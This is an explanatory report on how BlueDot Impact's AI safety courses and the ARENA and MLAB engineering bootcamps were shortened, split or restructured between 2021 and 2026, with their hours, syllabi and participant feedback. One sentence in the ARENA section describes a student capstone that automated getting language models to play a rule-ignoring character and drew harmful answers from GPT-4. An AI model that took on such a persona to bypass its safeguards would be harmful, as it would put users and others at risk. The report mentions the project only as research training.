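# The shortening of introductory AI safety courses, 2024 to 2025

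## What introductory AI safety courses are, and what it means to shorten one

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, above all from future systems far more capable than today's. Its technical researchers look for ways to keep such systems under human control and acting as their developers intend. Its policy researchers, who call their work AI governance, study the laws and institutions that could make companies and governments act carefully.

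An introductory AI safety course gives newcomers a working knowledge of the field's main arguments and some idea of the jobs in it. The best-known courses are free, online and run by nonprofits, because universities were slow to teach the subject. When the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, released its course on machine learning safety, it noted that nobody had yet built an AI safety course with the lectures, readings and assignments of a typical university course. Engineering students faced a similar gap. O'Rourke and McDougall ran a programming course for future safety researchers in 2023, and participants told them that their undergraduate degrees had not covered the transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models. A newcomer in 2020 therefore read blog posts in no particular order and, if confident enough, asked a researcher to explain the rest.

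### The reading-group format

The standard format grew out of a discussion group in Cambridge, England, that met to discuss AI safety papers. Newcomers came once, could not follow and did not return, and the experienced members kept explaining the same basic ideas. In late 2020 Richard Ngo, then a doctoral student at Cambridge, offered to write a curriculum to bring beginners up to the group's level. Ngo and another researcher, Evan Hubinger, tried it out in early 2021 on ten organisers of local groups. The next round ran online that summer, during the pandemic, and drew more than 150 participants from around the world. The organisers called the course AGI Safety Fundamentals. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work.

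Ngo published a revised version that autumn as *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021). The organisers put participants with similar knowledge of machine learning into groups of four to six. Each week for seven weeks, the members of each group read the same texts, did one of two exercises, and met for an hour and a half with a facilitator who already knew the field. The early weeks covered reasons to think advanced AI might be dangerous, and the later ones covered proposed technical solutions and, at the end, governance. By the curriculum's estimates, the core texts took between 80 minutes and a little over two hours to read in most weeks. Participants then had about four weeks for a project of their own, which they presented at a final session. Including an optional introductory week on machine learning for beginners, the course lasted about three months.

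Demand grew faster than the organisers had planned for. In *Jamie Bernardi since St John's*, Bernardi recalls starting the courses as a sideline to research and finding that they soon took over. In August 2022 Bernardi, Dewi Erwan and their colleagues founded the nonprofit BlueDot Impact with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. The team had previously worked within Cambridge Effective Altruism, a local branch of a movement whose members try to work out where their money and effort will do the most good. In its founding announcement, BlueDot Impact said that a separate organisation would let the team concentrate only on courses. BlueDot Impact became the largest provider in the field. According to its *About us* page, 400 people joined its first AI safety course in 2022, and it trained 3,500 people across all its subjects in 2024. The total passed 10,000 in 2026.

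By 2024 the courses had a settled weekly routine. BlueDot then ran its courses under the name AI Safety Fundamentals. Its *AI Alignment Course* scheduled two to three hours of reading and written exercises each week, followed by a two-hour video call, for eight weeks. Participants then spent four weeks on a project, each producing a piece of work. The course took about five hours a week. Educators call this a cohort-based course, because a small group reads the same material and meets on a fixed schedule to discuss it with a facilitator. BlueDot's groups had five to eight members.

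BlueDot Impact (2024) interviewed participants about those weeks. In one popular activity, each member prepared a case study and taught it to a partner. In another, pairs debated whether they agreed with a statement. One participant compared the course to learning a language, with the readings as vocabulary lists and the sessions as the place to practise. Almost all of the interviewees had finished the required reading every week, many out of a sense of duty to their group. However, all of them had stayed to the end of the taught weeks, because none of the dropouts BlueDot contacted replied.

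BlueDot Impact deliberately kept its courses part-time, at about five hours a week for two to three months, because it expected the most ambitious and skilled people to already have demanding jobs. Other organisations adopted much the same format. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* has eight weeks of study and four weeks of project work, also at about five hours a week. BlueDot estimated in its review of 2023 that more than 100 local groups were running their own courses from its curricula.

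### The engineering bootcamps

A second kind of introductory course is the programming bootcamp. Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, two Californian nonprofits, invited about 20 people to three weeks of full-time training in January 2022 (*Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*, 2021). Participants spent about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, writing code in pairs, in addition to lectures and readings, according to Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp*. The main bootcamp today is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which meets in London and ends with a capstone project. O'Rourke and McDougall planned its 2023 round as six weeks with at least 240 hours of work, and ARENA (2026) announced four to five weeks for the ninth round, in October and November 2026. A graduate of a five-week round,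 in *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, put the pair programming at six to seven hours a day. Bootcamps are introductory only in a loose sense, since applicants need to code well in Python and ARENA describes itself as "not a true entry-level AI safety programme".

### Four changes that go by the name of shortening

Calendar length, the time from the first session to the last, is easily confused with course hours, the total hours of reading, exercises and discussion. A provider can change either one without changing the other, or make a course feel shorter without changing either.

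A hypothetical 40-hour course runs for eight weeks, with five hours of sessions a week. The provider could keep all 40 hours but hold the sessions on eight consecutive days. A schoolteacher could then take the course in the summer holidays, but a nurse with no leave left could not take it at all. The syllabus would stay the same. The faster pace might be a problem, because participants would have one night between sessions, instead of a week, to think over an argument or catch up on reading. However, fewer illnesses and work crises would occur during eight days than during eight weeks.

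BlueDot Impact currently lets students choose between intensive and part-time formats. *AGI Strategy*, its usual starting course, takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, which BlueDot describes as "Same content, different pace". *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks.

Now suppose the provider keeps the eight weekly meetings but drops most of the reading, so that the course takes 20 hours. The nurse, who could never find five hours a week, may well find two and a half. The course still lasts eight weeks, so the objection to cramming does not apply. But the nurse studies much less, and the provider has to argue that the dropped texts were not worth the time or that people would have skipped them anyway.

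Student groups at Harvard and MIT took the reading that *AGI Safety Fundamentals* assigned for home and moved it all into the meetings. In *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, they reported running the course as eight two-hour meetings, or 16 hours in total. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) still lasts eight weeks with no work between meetings. BlueDot's largest cuts reduced both the number of weeks and the total hours. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track* lasted five days and took about 15 hours, and BlueDot adapted it from a course whose eight taught weeks took about 40 hours. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* (2025) went further for beginners, with a two-hour introduction called The Future of AI.

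A course can also take more hours while still lasting only a few days or weeks. In July 2026 BlueDot Impact listed its governance course at 25 hours. By November its *Frontier AI Governance* course took about 40 hours, over six days or six weeks. Participants in the six-day version study for more hours than members of the 2021 reading groups did in seven weeks. Not counting the project, those groups had an hour and a half of discussion and roughly two hours of reading a week, or about 25 hours in total.

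A provider can also split a course. If the invented provider divides its 40 hours into two four-week courses, one on the dangers of AI and one on the remedies, people can enrol in each separately. A lawyer who cares only about the dangers finishes in four weeks and receives a certificate, while a physicist who takes both still spends eight weeks and 40 hours. The argument for splitting is that people hesitate less over a small commitment and can skip the first half if they already know it. The risk is that some people who would have continued with a single course never enrol in the second course. Splitting also changes what the completion statistics mean, because a lawyer who leaves after four weeks counts as a dropout from the single course but as a graduate of the first short one, despite having learned the same things.

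BlueDot Impact's alignment and governance courses each had four introductory weeks, four weeks on the subject and five weeks for projects, and people who took both complained about repeating material. BlueDot's *Modular AI safety courses proposal*, from September 2024, would have made the introduction and the project separate courses. BlueDot now offers technical project work separately.

Finally, the provider can leave the course unchanged and start a new group every Monday. An engineer who applies on a Thursday then begins four days later, when under the old timetable they might have waited four months. This helps if enthusiasm fades between application and first session, as BlueDot believed when it wrote its proposal. By then it had already cut the longest wait from about a year to about three months. The argument would hold equally for a twelve-week course. Weekly starts are harder for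 the organisers, who need enough applicants and facilitators for every start date. Short courses make that easier, because the same facilitator is free again a week later.

In practice, the changes happened together. Someone who joined BlueDot Impact's alignment course in mid-2024 might have waited up to three months for it to start, and the course then took about 60 hours over twelve weeks, including a project. In March 2025, applications for BlueDot's *Intro to Transformative AI* closed on a Thursday, and the course ran from the following Monday to Friday, taking about 15 hours with no project. If the second group finished more often or learned less, it would be impossible to tell from this comparison alone whether the pace, the hours, the missing project or the quick start was responsible.

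### Formats from 2021 to 2026

Where a provider gave hours per day or per week, the table shows the total for the course. The five-day courses have a range because BlueDot advertised about 15 hours, but its daily plan of two hours' study and an hour and a half of discussion totals 17.5. The bootcamp figures for 2022 and 2025 cover full working days of programming and leave out lectures and reading.

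| Date | Course | Calendar length | Course hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | AGI Safety Fundamentals | 7 weeks, then 4 for an optional project | about 25, plus about 10 for the project |
| January 2022 | MLAB | 3 weeks | about 120–145 |
| February–April 2023 | BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*: Alignment Course | 12 weeks | about 48 |
| May–June 2023 | ARENA 2.0 | 6 weeks | at least 240 |
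| 2024 | AI Alignment Course | 12 weeks | about 60 |
| December 2024 | Intro to Transformative AI | 5 days | 15–17.5 |
| Early 2025 | AI Alignment Fast-Track | 5 days | 15–17.5 |
| 2025 | ARENA | 5 weeks | about 150–175 |
| 2025 | The Future of AI | self-paced | 2 |
| 2026 | AGI Strategy | 5 days or 5 weeks | 25 |
| 2026 | Technical AI Safety | 6 days or 6 weeks | 30 |
| November 2026 | Frontier AI Governance | 6 days or 6 weeks | about 40 |

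## How BlueDot shortened its courses, and what it cut

In mid-2024 BlueDot taught AI safety through two courses, one on governance and one on alignment, the technical work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A new round of each began roughly every four months. The courses were advertised as twelve weeks long, but the four introductory weeks, four weeks on the subject and five project weeks add up to thirteen. BlueDot probably counted the icebreaker as the extra week.

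The alignment course had eight taught units, which BlueDot Impact listed in this order:

1. AI and the years ahead: how and why people might build more advanced systems.
2. What is AI alignment?: why it is hard to make AI do what we want.
3. Reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback: a training method in which people or other models rate a model's answers, and the model learns to give answers that score well.
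4. Scalable oversight: ways to supervise models whose work is too complex for people to check directly.
5. Robustness, unlearning and control: making models harder to trick, removing dangerous knowledge from them, and limiting the damage if a model works against its operators.
6. Mechanistic interpretability: working out what happens inside a neural network.
7. Technical governance approaches: measuring and reducing the risks of releasing a model.
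8. Contributing to AI safety: what participants could do next.

Units 9 to 12 were for the project. Participants tested an idea quickly, spent two weeks developing it and then published a write-up.

### Changes within the twelve-week course

Up to the March 2024 round, participants also had a "week 0" on the basics of machine learning, with reading and exercises but no discussion. They had to complete it in the same week as their icebreaker, and people confused the two. BlueDot removed week 0 before the June round (BlueDot Impact, 2024). It moved the essential material into unit 1, moved some of unit 1 to unit 2, and made a few resources optional because the rest of the course did not depend on them. This saved participants some reading, but the course still took the same number of weeks because week 0 had shared a week with the icebreaker.

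In the same round, six months before its first five-day course, BlueDot lengthened the taught part of its alignment course from seven weeks to eight by adding the unit on robustness, unlearning and control. Participants had shown interest in robustness and unlearning, and control had fit awkwardly in the governance unit.

In October 2024, Adam Jones, BlueDot's technical AI specialist, reviewed the June round in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*. Jones (2024) considered dropping the new control unit because later weeks did not build on it, there were few good resources, and people could easily learn the topic afterwards. Jones also suspected that the extra week had lowered attendance. Some of the feedback supported making the course longer, however. Several participants found the interpretability readings very hard and suggested spreading them over two sessions, and some thought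 20 hours was too little for a substantial project.

### The modular proposal

Jones had already drafted a proposal for a larger change in September 2024, which was to split the courses into three parts that people could take separately. While designing a course on AI regulation, Jones had noticed that the introductory sessions were the same ones BlueDot had written before, and that many of the people who would want the new course had already taken them.

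The first part was a five-session introduction to how developers build AI systems, what they are building and why, the risks and benefits of AI, and what AI safety is. Students would work through it alone and at their own pace, and could start at any time without applying. Each session would have more reading and exercises than those of the existing courses, to make up for the lack of discussions. Software would mark the multiple-choice questions, and other students or perhaps a language model would mark the written answers. Students would complete the course by passing all five sessions.

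BlueDot Impact expected the introduction to replace the first two or three taught sessions of the alignment and governance courses. The alignment course would also lose its governance session, which would have left four or five of its eight taught weeks. Jones wondered about starting these courses every month, but thought that BlueDot would need much better systems to manage it.

The third part was the project. Jones knew people who already worked in AI safety and had skipped the alignment course because they did not want to do a project. A separate project course would let them take only the teaching and let others do several projects. Jones also saw a risk that fewer people would do a project at all. The proposal allowed alternatives to a month of project work, such as a hackathon or an intensive week of writing.

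Jones gave several reasons for the change, including long waits and dropouts. The proposal's only very short formats were for project work, and it did not include teaching the alignment or governance course in a single week.

### The five-day courses

BlueDot's first separate introductory course ran from 2 to 6 December 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Launching a 5-day Intro to Transformative AI course* (2024) gives the workload as three hours a day, and BlueDot's *5 day intro to transformative AI course* lists 20 places per course. "Transformative AI" means AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did.

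The topics closely followed Jones's proposal. BlueDot Impact gave the first two units nearly the same titles Jones had suggested, "How AI systems work" and "What AI systems are people building, and why?". The third, "The Promise of AI", corresponded to Jones's session on benefits.

The format was very different, because participants had to apply, start on a fixed Monday and join a daily 90-minute discussion with a facilitator. They earned a certificate by attending every discussion and completing the required study, with no tests. Jones had left open in the proposal whether the introduction should have facilitators, and had warned that if it did, BlueDot would need an application process to limit numbers. The course took 20 people at a time, whereas a self-paced one could have taken almost anyone.

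A week later, from 9 to 13 December, BlueDot ran the first Alignment Fast-Track, also with 20 places. It described the course as an experiment that it might not repeat, but ran it again in January and February 2025 and added a version for governance. The *AI Governance Fast-Track* was for people who already knew how a bill becomes law. BlueDot directed anyone who could not spare 15 hours in a week to the twelve-week governance course, which it still offered.

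Both fast-tracks assumed that participants had completed Intro to Transformative AI or something equivalent. A 15-hour fast-track was more than 60% shorter than the full alignment course, which had 40 taught hours. Newcomers also had to take the introduction, which brought their total to about 30 hours, or 35 by BlueDot's daily timetable. They could complete both in the first two weeks of December, with one weekend off, so for them the course dates were shortened far more than the teaching time.

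BlueDot also used the five-day format for other subjects. Its *Economics of Transformative AI Fast-Track*, which required no technical background, taught working economists and graduate students the technical basics and had them debate what advanced AI might do to the economy. Its *Writing Intensive* resembled the writing week that Jones had suggested. People who had taken a BlueDot course spent about 15 hours turning something they had learned into a published article, with feedback from their group and, if they met the deadline, from an AI safety expert. For people who wanted to write, it could replace the old project phase, although it gave them less time and no opportunity to run experiments in code.

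The fast-tracks in alignment and governance ended with the round that began on 24 February 2025. The Alignment Fast-Track had existed for just under twelve weeks, slightly less time than one round of the course BlueDot adapted it from. Intro to Transformative AI and the Writing Intensive continued in March, with a new round of each starting every week.

### The 2025 portfolio and the current courses

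Later in 2025 BlueDot announced a complete redesign. BlueDot Impact (2025) wrote that o3, a reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024, had persuaded the team that its courses were not comprehensive enough. The stated aim was to widen coverage, not to shorten the courses. After interviewing more than 50 experts, the team organised its plans around "defence in depth", the engineering principle of using several independent safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. It described five layers for AI: preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting dangerous capabilities, constraining what models can do, making society resilient to attacks, and adapting to a world with advanced AI.

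BlueDot's plan had three levels. The first was a two-hour introduction, The Future of AI, open to everyone. The second had four parallel courses: AGI Strategy, AI Governance, Defensive Engineering and Technical AI Safety. The third, advanced programmes on particular problems, would follow once BlueDot had hired specialists to design them. BlueDot planned to launch the second level in late 2025 and the rest over the following year.

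BlueDot Impact carried out only part of its 2025 plan. *Running versions of our courses 2026* (2026) listed four facilitated courses in February: AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety, Frontier AI Governance and Biosecurity. It did not list Defensive Engineering. In the 2025 plan, AGI Strategy was a course for leaders and entrepreneurs, parallel to the other three. BlueDot Impact now recommends it to anyone serious about the subject and notes that most people start there. It has in effect become the shared introduction that Jones proposed, although it takes 25 hours and has facilitators.

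In April 2026 BlueDot Impact was rejecting more than half of the applicants to AGI Strategy and about 75% of those to Frontier AI Governance. It still offers self-paced introductions that are open to anyone, but only as much shorter courses, such as the two-hour Future of AI. According to BlueDot Impact's *Course website consolidation*, that course has interactive demonstrations and exercises built into the text.

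The three AI courses now come in intensive and part-time versions, so someone with a free week can study the same material as someone with one free evening a week. In early 2025, anyone who wanted a slower pace had to take a different and much longer course.

BlueDot has also begun to experiment with full-time, in-person programmes. BlueDot Impact's *Context Week* brought 24 people to Berkeley for four days in late summer 2026 to read, debate and write career plans. BlueDot Impact's *Programs* advertises an eight-week, full-time Deep Field Fellowship in San Francisco, starting in February 2027, with flights, housing and food covered. At 40 hours a week, the fellowship would take 320 hours, more than five times as long as the 2024 alignment course.

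### What happened to each part of the syllabus

The table matches each part of the 2024 alignment course to the 2026 courses, using the May lesson list for Technical AI Safety and the September list for AGI Strategy. Where only a lesson's title is known, the match is a best guess.

| In the 2024 alignment course | In 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning basics (week 0, then unit 1) | AI Foundations, a two-hour self-paced course | Made a prerequisite |
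| How and why AI advances (unit 1) | AGI Strategy, units 1 and 2 | Moved |
| What alignment is (unit 2) | Technical AI Safety, unit 1 | Kept |
| Learning from feedback (unit 3) | Technical AI Safety, unit 2 | Kept |
| Scalable oversight (unit 4) | Technical AI Safety, without a unit of its own | Kept, probably with less time |
| Robustness (unit 5) | No lesson named after it | Probably reduced |
| Unlearning (unit 5) | No lesson named after it | Probably dropped |
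| Control (unit 5) | Technical AI Safety, probably unit 5 | Kept |
| Interpretability (unit 6) | Technical AI Safety, unit 4 | Kept |
| Testing models for danger (unit 7) | Technical AI Safety, unit 3 | Kept, with a whole unit |
| Other governance (unit 7) | Frontier AI Governance | Moved |
| Contributing to the field (unit 8) | Last unit of both courses | Kept |
| Project (units 9–12) | Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | Moved |
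| – | How one AI company tests its models; "Break the kill chain" | Added to Technical AI Safety |
| – | Authoritarianism; biological misuse; slowing AI development; objections | Added in AGI Strategy |

BlueDot dropped very little outright. Unlearning is the topic it most likely dropped, and that had been in the course only since June 2024. Jones had considered scrapping control, but it is still one of the five topics BlueDot advertises for its Technical AI Safety course, along with alignment, interpretability, scalable oversight, and evaluations (tests of what a model can and will do).

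BlueDot had already taught some of the material in the last two rows. Its 2024 governance course had sessions on the benefits and the risks of AI, and part of Jones's introduction was modeled on them. These sessions count as additions only for someone who would previously have taken the alignment course alone.

The technical material also takes nearly as much time as before. In 2024, units 3 to 7 took 20 to 25 hours altogether. The corresponding material now fills units 2 to 5 of Technical AI Safety. BlueDot Impact's study times for those four units add up to 11 hours and 20 minutes, and discussions bring the total to a little over 19 hours. Participants therefore spend about one to six hours less on the technical subjects. Having one fewer discussion saves two hours.

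For participants who take only Technical AI Safety, most of the loss is at the start and end of the course. They may begin without having studied why AI is advancing or what the main dangers are, because BlueDot strongly recommends AGI Strategy but does not require it. They also finish without having done a project.

BlueDot revises these courses often, so any comparison soon goes out of date. In April 2026 its main introductory course, AGI Strategy, still had a unit on three layers of protection called "Defence in Depth". BlueDot had organised its whole 2025 portfolio around that principle, but by September 2026 it had replaced the unit with "Strategies for the AGI Transition". In the April version of the unit on dangers, students chose between lessons on concentrated power, the gradual loss of human influence, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. The September version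 has lessons on loss of control, authoritarianism and biological misuse.

### The project as a separate course

In 2024 every participant in the alignment course was supposed to do a project, and BlueDot gave the certificate only to those who submitted one. But participants in the *AI Governance Course* earned one certificate at the end of the taught weeks and another for a project. The technical project is now a separate course with its own application.

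BlueDot Impact has also changed the length of its Project Sprint, which it listed at 30 hours in its July 2026 index of courses. By November, its *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint* allowed 25 hours to produce a published project, with a one-hour group meeting each week to discuss progress with an expert. Participants in the January 2026 round had five weeks. Both figures are more than the 20 hours that some participants found too short in 2024.

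Fewer kinds of people can now easily do a project. Applicants to the project course should be comfortable writing code, and graduates of Technical AI Safety have priority. Participants who cannot code may write something instead, such as a reflection on an earlier BlueDot course. The July index lists no project course for governance, so a civil servant who would have written a policy paper in weeks 9 to 12 of the old course now has to arrange that work outside a project course. The nearest substitute in the taught courses is a "1-pager", which is allotted an hour in Technical AI Safety and is optional in AGI Strategy.

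This part of the redesign follows Jones's proposal most closely, at least for technical students. It also carries the proposal's main risk, because anyone who does not apply a second time never does a project.

### Course hours in 2024 and 2026

AI Safety Fundamentals advertised the 2024 alignment course at about five hours a week, but its breakdown of reading and discussion adds up to four to five. At that rate, the eight taught weeks took 32 to 40 hours, and the 20-hour project brought the total to 52 to 60. Participants probably spent closer to 60 hours, since Jones found that BlueDot had often underestimated how long the technical readings took.

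Intro to Transformative AI, at 15 hours, took a quarter of that time. But Jones had designed the introduction to replace two or three weekly sessions, which would have taken 10 to 15 hours in the old course. It was never a 60-hour course condensed into five days. A fair comparison has to add up the courses that a newcomer would take to cover similar ground:

| Route | Taught hours | Project hours | Total |
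|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment course, mid-2024 | about 40 | 20 | about 60 |
| Intro to Transformative AI and Alignment Fast-Track, early 2025 | 30–35 | none | 30–35 |
| Technical AI Safety alone, 2026 | 30 | none | 30 |
| AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and Project Sprint, 2026 | 55 | 25 | 80 |
| Governance course, mid-2024 | about 40 | about 20 | about 60 |
| Frontier AI Governance, late 2026 | about 40 | none | about 40 |

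People who follow BlueDot's full technical route now study for about 20 hours more than participants did in 2024, with less repetition. Those who stop after Technical AI Safety study for half as long, which in 2024 would have meant dropping out of a course.

The governance course is the clearest example of BlueDot Impact shortening a course's schedule without cutting its teaching hours. The course is now listed at 40 hours, up from 25 in the July index. This is consistent with BlueDot's description of six units, each with four to five hours of reading and exercises and a two-hour discussion, for a total of 36 to 42 hours. The 2024 version had about as many hours spread over eight taught weeks, while the current one takes six weeks or six days.

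BlueDot also relaxed the governance course's entry requirements over the same months. In April 2026 applicants needed AGI Strategy or equivalent knowledge. By July BlueDot only recommended AGI Strategy, and by November it required no earlier course. When each course took 25 hours, a newcomer who needed both would have studied for 50 hours. The governance course now takes 40 hours, but a newcomer can take it without AGI Strategy, so the total is 10 hours shorter.

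## Full-time engineering bootcamps and how long they last

ARENA, the engineering bootcamp in London, also became shorter in 2024. It took six weeks in 2023 and four in early 2024, and has taken five since autumn 2024. It had never been a part-time reading group that lasted for months, and even its small first round had five full-time participants.

### How a bootcamp works

ARENA takes a month of full-time work, while a reading group takes a few hours a week and lets people keep their jobs. ARENA scheduled its early 2024 round for nine to five on weekdays, with nothing compulsory at weekends. Participants also prepare at home. For the autumn 2026 round, ARENA estimated about eight hours of reading and exercises on linear algebra and PyTorch, a programming library for building neural networks.

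A day at ARENA usually starts with a lecture on the main ideas. Participants then work through programming exercises in pairs. At the end of the day they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their comments on pairing to find them partners they work well with. Teaching assistants help pairs who are stuck, and in summer 2026 participants could call one over on Slack. ARENA reported that several participants that summer named the teaching as one of the best things about the course. The group disagreed more about pair programming than about anything else, although most liked it.

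Participants in a programming course can't skip material as easily as members of a reading group can, because later exercises often need code or ideas from earlier ones. When ARENA planned an online version of its early 2024 round, it warned applicants that they would have to build a transformer themselves before starting any of the material on transformers.

ARENA meets at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office it shares with research organisations, other training programmes and BlueDot Impact. About 80 to 100 people worked there in autumn 2024, according to ARENA. Participants in summer 2026 repeatedly said they learned most about the wider field over lunch and dinner with these people. Four participants also found the office so crowded that they had trouble concentrating.

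In the last week, participants do a capstone, a small research project guided by a mentor. *ARENA 2.0*, by O'Rourke and McDougall, describes several from 2023. One group automated a way to get language models to play a character who ignores the usual safety rules, and used it to draw harmful answers from GPT-4 and two other models. Several participants kept working on their projects long after the course ended.

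### A week on transformers and interpretability

After an optional first week on the basics of neural networks, participants spend five days on transformers and interpretability.

Participants first write the parts of a transformer like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, then train it and use it to generate text. Next they learn to use TransformerLens, a software library for reading and changing the numbers that pass between a model's layers.

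They use these tools to repeat well-known experiments. In one, they look for induction heads, which are components that find where the current word appeared earlier in the text and predict that the same word will follow it again. If a story has mentioned "Marta Quill" once, an induction head helps the model write "Quill" the next time "Marta" appears.

Another experiment uses sentences such as "When Priya and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the bag to", which a good model completes with "Priya". To find out which components produce that answer, participants replace one component's output with its output on a different sentence and check whether the model still gets the name right. Repeating this for many components shows how the information moves through the model. In the early 2024 round, this was one of several two-day projects that participants could choose towards the end of the week.

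The week also covers superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Participants study sparse autoencoders, networks trained to separate these concepts. They train linear probes, simple classifiers used to test whether a model's internal activity contains certain information, such as whether a statement is true. They also try to change a model's behaviour by altering that activity while it runs.

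Few people finish all of this week's material. Everyone is meant to do the core exercises and then choose from a large set of others. In summer 2026, several participants found the week more intense than the rest of the course, and some said that they and others had got only about halfway through. Nine of the 26 participants still chose it as a favourite, more than chose any other week.

About ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, mostly for being rushed, though a similar number praised them. Some suggested longer lectures and less pair programming. Others wanted to read the material first and use the group session for questions, which is how BlueDot's courses already work.

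### From three weeks to six, and then to five

ARENA took much of its design from MLAB, the bootcamp that Redwood Research started in 2022. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Ned Ruggeri, who co-founded a programming school, designed the curriculum for Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure. Redwood Research's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* reports that the first round had 28 participants. Both rounds lasted three weeks, and the second ran in August and September 2022. Redwood Research has no plans for a third.

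Some organisers thought even three weeks was more than they needed. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* advertised a two-week version for about ten people. Its organisers noted that another bootcamp, WMLB, had condensed the curriculum similarly the year before.

ARENA 2.0, the program's second round, ran for six weeks from 22 May to 30 June 2023, twice as long as MLAB. In its call for applicants, ARENA said that the extra time would let participants go deeper into the material and do more open-ended projects with supervision.

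The third round, in January 2024, took four weeks and had 11 participants. ARENA also made the first week optional for people who already knew the basics, so an experienced participant could finish in three weeks, as at MLAB. The fourth round, in September 2024, had 33 participants and took five weeks, as has every round since. The first week is still optional, but most people attend it. In 2024, 25 of 33 did, and in summer 2026 all but two did.

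The table shows how many working days were spent on each topic. The figure for the 2023 project is the number of working days left in the six weeks after the other topics.

| Topic | ARENA 2.0 (2023) | ARENA 3.0 (early 2024) | ARENA 4.0 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 5 | 5, optional | 5, optional |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 5 | 5 |
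| Training at scale | 4 | – | – |
| Evaluations | – | – | 5 |
| Final project | about 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 25 |

ARENA added back a week in autumn 2024 and used it for a new subject. It never restored the days it had cut from interpretability and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

### What ARENA cut and what it added

The largest cut was the chapter on training at scale, which taught participants to train large models across many processors. It had the lowest ratings in 2023, with a median of 5 out of 10 for how well structured the material was, compared with 6 for reinforcement learning and 9 for interpretability. Participants had worked mostly with ready-made software libraries, which hid the details they wanted to understand. O'Rourke and McDougall thought much of the problem was that they had tested the later chapters less thoroughly than the earlier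 ones. They decided to move the most important parts of the training at scale chapter into other chapters.

Despite the chapter's poor ratings, most participants said they could not have learned the material on training at scale without ARENA. Interpretability was the only other subject most of them said this about.

O'Rourke and McDougall also called the six-week round "quite expensive to run" and thought they could keep most of its value on a much smaller budget. They named one saving, which was cheaper desks at LISA. In the same report, they sketched a four-week curriculum but did not say that cost was the reason for it. Cost was probably part of the reason, since two fewer weeks of meals, desks and teaching would save money.

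ARENA also spent less on each participant's living costs. In 2023 it had planned to pay stipends of about $3,000 to $4,500, out of which participants would pay for their own accommodation. In early 2024 it paid no stipend and offered £1,000 towards housing and £500 towards travel, with meals provided. It still pays no stipend, but it now covers travel, accommodation and food in full, and the later rounds are longer than the 2024 minimum.

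O'Rourke and McDougall had considered adding evaluations in 2023 but held back, partly because they wanted experts to help and partly because they worried that good public teaching material might also help people who were making AI more capable. A year later ARENA added a full week on evaluations because it considered them crucial to AI safety and knew of no good teaching materials. Participants learn to decide which dangers a test should look for, generate test questions with a language model, and build and test AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

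The new week had problems at first, including bugs in the code. Only one to four people chose it as their favourite part in each of the four rounds from spring 2025 to summer 2026. Participants also thought they could have learned much of it alone. If ARENA wanted to return to four weeks, this would be the easiest week to remove. However, several people who criticised it in 2026 said that ARENA should keep it.

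In early 2024 the final project was to replicate a published paper, but from the autumn participants again chose their own capstones. ARENA explained that some of them felt the course ended too abruptly, so from spring 2025 the capstone week doubled as a careers week, with talks on finding work and conversations with former participants. This gave participants more help with their next steps but added more to a week that many already wanted to extend.

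After the January 2026 round, ARENA made its biggest addition, a chapter by McDougall on alignment science, which covers experiments on how and why models misbehave. One of its topics is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to do one narrow bad thing, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. The chapter has five sets of exercises, each designed to take one or two days, so doing them all would take one to two working weeks.

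By summer 2026 ARENA had also added material on interpretability, AI control, and training models with problems whose answers a computer can check, but it had not made the course longer. Participants liked the alignment science exercises but found some sets too long for a day. The course now contains far more than anyone can finish in five weeks, and each participant covers a different part of it.

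### What participants thought of the length

Since spring 2025, ARENA has asked participants on the last day whether the course was too short, too long or about right. ARENA did not report how many answered "about right" in autumn 2025, so the figure in the table is based on the assumption that everyone who did not answer "too short" or "too long" was satisfied with the length.

| Round | Participants | Too short | About right | Too long |
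|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0, April–May 2025 | 28 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| 6.0, September–October 2025 | 27 | 8 | 18 | 1 |
| 7.0, January–February 2026 | 29 | 5 | 23 | 1 |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 26 | 6 | 20 | 0 |

Over the four rounds, 21 of 110 participants wanted a longer course and four wanted a shorter one. The differences between rounds are hard to interpret. The number who found the course too short rose from two to eight between the first two rounds in the table, although ARENA described the two rounds as essentially identical in structure. With fewer than 30 people in each group, differences in a few participants' personalities could explain the change.

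In autumn 2025, participants mainly wanted two weeks on interpretability and more time for the capstone. Two weeks would have been slightly more than the eight days interpretability had in 2023. In January 2026, participants said that there was more to learn and that they would have enjoyed learning it, and some wanted a longer research project.

In summer 2026, after the curriculum had grown, participants asked for time more than for content. They wanted to review the material, organise what they had learned and catch up if they fell behind. Some again suggested a longer capstone. A longer course could meet these requests, but so could a five-week course with fewer exercises.

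ARENA decided after the autumn 2025 round to keep the course at five weeks. There is little reason in the survey to cut it further, but the survey covers only people who could spend a month or more in London. It leaves out those who could not arrange that much time away, whom a shorter bootcamp might attract. Even among the autumn 2024 participants, several said that ARENA had given them too little notice to arrange five weeks of leave easily.

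### Bootcamps of about a week

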